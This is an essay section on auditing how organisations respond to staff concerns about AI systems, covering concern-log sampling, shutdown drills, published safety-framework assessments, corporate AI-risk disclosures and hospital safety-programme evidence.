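The reviewer asks for the whole uncertainty log, including entries that managers have merged, closed or deleted, and draws a random sample from it. Managers should not choose the sample, because they would tend to pick the concerns they handled well. The reviewer should leave out recent entries that nobody could be expected to have answered yet. If a few concerns involve possible deaths or ruinous losses, it is worth tracing all of them too, and reporting them separately so that they don't distort the percentages.

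A sample from the log cannot reveal concerns that were never logged. Financial auditors have the same problem, so they check that ledger entries have receipts and also that receipts appear in the ledger. The reviewer can similarly take 20 doubts from complaints, team chats and support tickets and look for each in the log. If eight are missing, careful handling of the logged concerns is much less reassuring.

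For each concern, the reviewer looks for records that people made at the time, rather than relying on a manager's later summary.

| Stage | What to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | Who noticed the problem, and how long it took to reach the log | Emails, chats, support tickets |
| Ownership | Whether one named person had the question and the staff to answer it | The log's edit history, staff rotas |
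| Answer | Whether the reply addressed the evidence and reached the person who raised it | The reply itself |
| Decision | Who decided what to do in the meantime, and why | Minutes, approval records |
| Action | Whether anyone changed the system or the procedure | Release records, current settings |
| Closure | Whether anyone obtained the evidence that the entry said would settle the question | Test results |

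A reviewer should give the dates as much weight as the outcomes. If a doubt sat in a team chat for 50 days and then got an answer two days after someone logged it, a reviewer who reads only the log would think the response took two days. The reviewer should count from the first mention and compare the total with how quickly the fault could have caused harm. The reviewer should also check the current settings, because customers may still be able to use a feature that the minutes record as restricted.

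Next, the reviewer talks privately to the people who raised concerns and asks whether the answer dealt with what they meant, whether they would raise another concern, and what they have decided not to mention. The reviewer should also speak to a few people who have never raised a concern and a few who have left, because people who used the process and stayed are likely to view it more favourably than the others. In a small team, even a summary of one interview can identify the person, so it is safer to report patterns across several teams.

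Finally, the reviewer tests whether staff can stop the system. This is the shutdown drill described earlier, except that the reviewer picks the time, perhaps a Sunday evening, and warns only the people needed to keep the drill safe. With a week to prepare, staff would show only that they can stop the system when they are ready. If stopping the live system would put people at risk, the reviewer can use a copy, as long as the people on duty use their real telephones and permissions.

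A board member with one day could trace five concerns and call two of the people who raised them. If 30% of concerns never get an answer, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five went unanswered. This check can reveal that concerns go unanswered, but five is too few to estimate how often.

### Forty concerns at a city council

In an invented example, a city council uses AI systems to check benefit claims and answer residents' questions. The council logged 400 concerns in the past year, and an auditor traces a random sample of 40. She finds that 28 got a written answer and 6 led to a changed decision.

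The share with a written answer is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. That would be enough for the auditor to reject a chief executive's claim that staff almost always get a reply, or a critic's claim that the council ignores most concerns. But the auditor can't tell from this sample whether the true rate is 60% or 80%, so a figure of 75% next year wouldn't show that the council had improved. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would mean tracing about 180 concerns. The auditor would usually learn more by finding out why 12 people got no answer. If nine of them turn out to be contractors, the council has a specific fault that it can fix.

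A written reply can also be worthless, so someone who understands the systems should read all 28 and count how many addressed the evidence.

Of the 40 concerns sampled, 15% changed a decision, with an interval of about 7% to 29%, but there is no right figure to compare this with. Since most early doubts are unfounded, a well-run organisation may change few decisions, and a high share might mean that staff wait for proof before they speak up. A result of zero would have been easier to interpret, because if the council acted on one concern in ten, the chance of finding none in a sample of 40 would be only about 1.5%.

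The auditor can get closer to the real question by giving two outside engineers all 40 concerns and the evidence available at the time, but not the outcomes. Suppose the engineers pick nine concerns that should have led to a change, and the council acted on five of them. The board should then spend its meeting on the other four. The engineers may be mistaken, and they can judge only what somebody wrote down.

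None of these figures shows that residents were harmed less, because the council could answer every logged concern promptly while the most dangerous fault went unnoticed.

The board may also ask why the log has doubled from 200 concerns the year before. The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and what share they report. If staff noticed 1,000 problems last year and reported 20%, then noticed 800 this year and reported 50%, the log would double even though they noticed fewer problems. Staff report more errors when they feel safe admitting them, as nurses did in the hospital units Edmondson studied.

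The auditor can check whether that has happened by measuring the error rate in a random sample of claims that the AI system checked. If that rate is steady or falling and the extra reports mostly describe small, early doubts, the rise in reports is probably good news. If the error rate has also risen, the system is probably getting worse.

### What published assessments measure

Outsiders can rarely trace concerns inside a company, and most published assessments rely on what organisations write about themselves. METR's reviews of Anthropic are an exception, as they drew on internal records.

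*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored less than a firm promise. One part of the assessment, risk governance, covered who decides, who can challenge them and how staff report problems. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

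Ten of the 12 developers scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model, but seven scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release. None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 75% on governance, so a lack of known methods does not explain the low scores.

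A low score means that a promise is missing from the document, but the developer may still do the work. Developers also sometimes fail to do what they promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the document that would have contained them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came second on governance, so that placing should be treated with some caution. The scores do not cover the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

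The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence, including test results, news reports and a company survey. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came top with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences between companies mean little, because the reviewers chose their own weights and not all of them graded every area. The index is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

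Google DeepMind finished well ahead of Meta in this index, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework contains more of them. Neither ranking is wrong, but the index is a better guide to how a company behaves because it is based on more than the company's framework.

The index is most useful here for comparing whistleblowing policies with what companies have done. Reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. These records include only cases that became public. Some reviewers noted that nobody had reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but that could mean either that employees were treated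 fairly or that they were afraid to speak up. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

Organisations that merely use AI have had less scrutiny. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 Australian organisations that assessed themselves online. While 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and declining performance in live systems, so at least a quarter had a committee but lacked such processes. Just 17% had oversight suited to systems that learn or act on their own, and 21% gave the public a way to seek redress for harm.

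The average score was 44 out of 100, close to the earlier 43 in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), an online survey of 418 people who decide on AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees. Fifth Quadrant, a research company that also sells advice on responsible AI, takes the similarity as a sign that 44 is a fair national figure. This is weak support, because people in both surveys described their own organisations and may have exaggerated to the same degree. But exaggeration would not easily explain the gap between committees and monitoring, unless people exaggerate more about committees.

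Two studies from October 2026 examine what large companies tell the public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They used a language model to find and classify passages, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%.

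Companies did not concentrate on the risks that experts considered most severe. Among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. The sample leaves out some leading developers because they were not publicly listed. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some action against risks. Saeri and colleagues had hoped to link each risk to the action a company was taking against it, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. An outsider therefore usually cannot trace a publicly acknowledged risk to a company's response.

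In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tracked 1,362 listed British companies through 9,821 annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had risk disclosure rated as substantive, meaning that the company described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls or targets. That figure probably understates how many companies disclosed something useful, because each report received the rating given to most of its passages, even if one passage was substantive and the rest were generic.

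Only seven reports in the collection disclosed harm from AI. The language model that classified the passages was unreliable at identifying harm. In a validation set of 474 passages, it wrongly labelled 40 as describing harm, so the researchers manually checked every passage it gave that label. Seven is very low given that companies increasingly use AI, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurred, since companies may not have noticed harm or may not have thought it important enough for an annual report.

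| Assessment | What it measures on paper | What it measures in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments in developers' safety frameworks | Nothing directly |
| Future of Life Institute | Policies, frameworks and survey answers | Test results, publicised incidents and known treatment of whistleblowers |
| Fifth Quadrant | Controls that organisations say they have | Nothing directly, since nobody inspected the controls |
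| Saeri and colleagues | AI risks that large companies acknowledge | Nothing directly |
| Jaworski and Sutton | How often and how specifically annual reports discuss AI risk | Harm, but only if the company disclosed it |

### Whether the recommended practices reduce harm

An organisation could do well in the tracing exercise and still harm as many people as before. Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether responding to uncertainty reduces harm, because they have run high-reliability and safety-culture programmes for years and routinely count some kinds of harm.

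Comparing a hospital only with its own past can make a safety programme look more effective than it was. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained staff to prevent errors, changed how it investigated the causes of harm and shared the lessons. Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that serious safety events had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. But the study had no comparison hospital, and hospitals often start such programmes after an unusually bad period, after which some improvement is likely anyway.

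Benning and colleagues (2011) put a British programme, the Safer Patients Initiative, to a stricter test by comparing nine English hospitals in its second phase with nine similar hospitals outside it. Care improved in several ways in both groups, and on most measures the researchers detected no additional benefit from the programme. They acknowledged that they might have reached a different conclusion without the comparison group. The programme may still have had a modest benefit, which would have been hard to detect because hospitals outside it were adopting similar practices at the time.

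In Michigan, more than 100 intensive care units joined a programme to reduce infections from the tubes that doctors place in large veins. It combined a short list of hygiene steps with work on safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use within 18 months. England copied the programme, with units joining in stages. The rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days, but Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the fall did not speed up after units received the training. They concluded that it was probably part of a wider national trend. They could see this because the units started at different times. With a simple before-and-after comparison, they would have attributed the whole fall to the programme.

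In 2013, Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of efforts to improve hospital safety culture. Most reported some improvement in culture or patients' outcomes, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak, largely because most of the studies were before-and-after comparisons. It is reasonable to believe some of these programmes help, especially those that include specific changes to care. There is much less reason to believe that adopting the general principles of high reliability will prevent a predictable number of injuries.

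The evidence from AI is thinner still. Deng and colleagues covered 161 peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three observed people at work while questioning them, and two ran controlled experiments. To find the papers, the reviewers started with 45 they already knew, searched several databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two reviewers recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole group helped sort these into themes.

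Those two experiments may not be the only ones. Deng and colleagues included only research with people who work on AI in industry, so their search would usually have excluded a trial of a safety procedure in a public hospital. Only nine of the included papers had participants from Asia. The shortage of experiments still matters, because interviews cannot show how much harm a procedure prevents. In several of the studies, practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise, a problem that an assessment of policies would not detect.

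### What stronger evidence would look like

A trial that introduced these practices at randomly chosen workplaces would have to be very large to show whether they reduce serious harm. If 2% of workplaces have a serious AI incident each year and the practices halve that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 workplaces in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

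A smaller trial could measure the response instead. For example, a bank with 60 branches could introduce uncertainty logs, compulsory written replies and shutdown drills at 30 randomly chosen branches, and at the rest a year later. During that year, researchers would plant harmless faults at every branch, such as fictitious loan applications that the AI system wrongly rejects. They would record when someone notices, whom that person tells and when anyone acts. Staff should know that such tests will happen, but not when.

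If branches with the new practices dealt with 60% of the faults in time and the others dealt with 40%, that would be good evidence that the practices improve the response. We would still have to infer that customers come to less harm, because real faults may be harder to notice than planted ones. The researchers would also have to account for several faults at one branch testing the same few people.

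New laws offer another opportunity. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers not covered by the rule. The comparison helps separate the rule's effect from changes happening across Europe anyway.

Researchers could try something similar with the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems. Well before those duties take effect, they could start following hospitals in the EU and similar hospitals elsewhere that use the same AI tool. They would have to measure an outcome that hospitals already record for other reasons, such as how often the tool missed a disease that doctors later confirmed. Incident reports would not be suitable, because the law itself could increase the number of reports.
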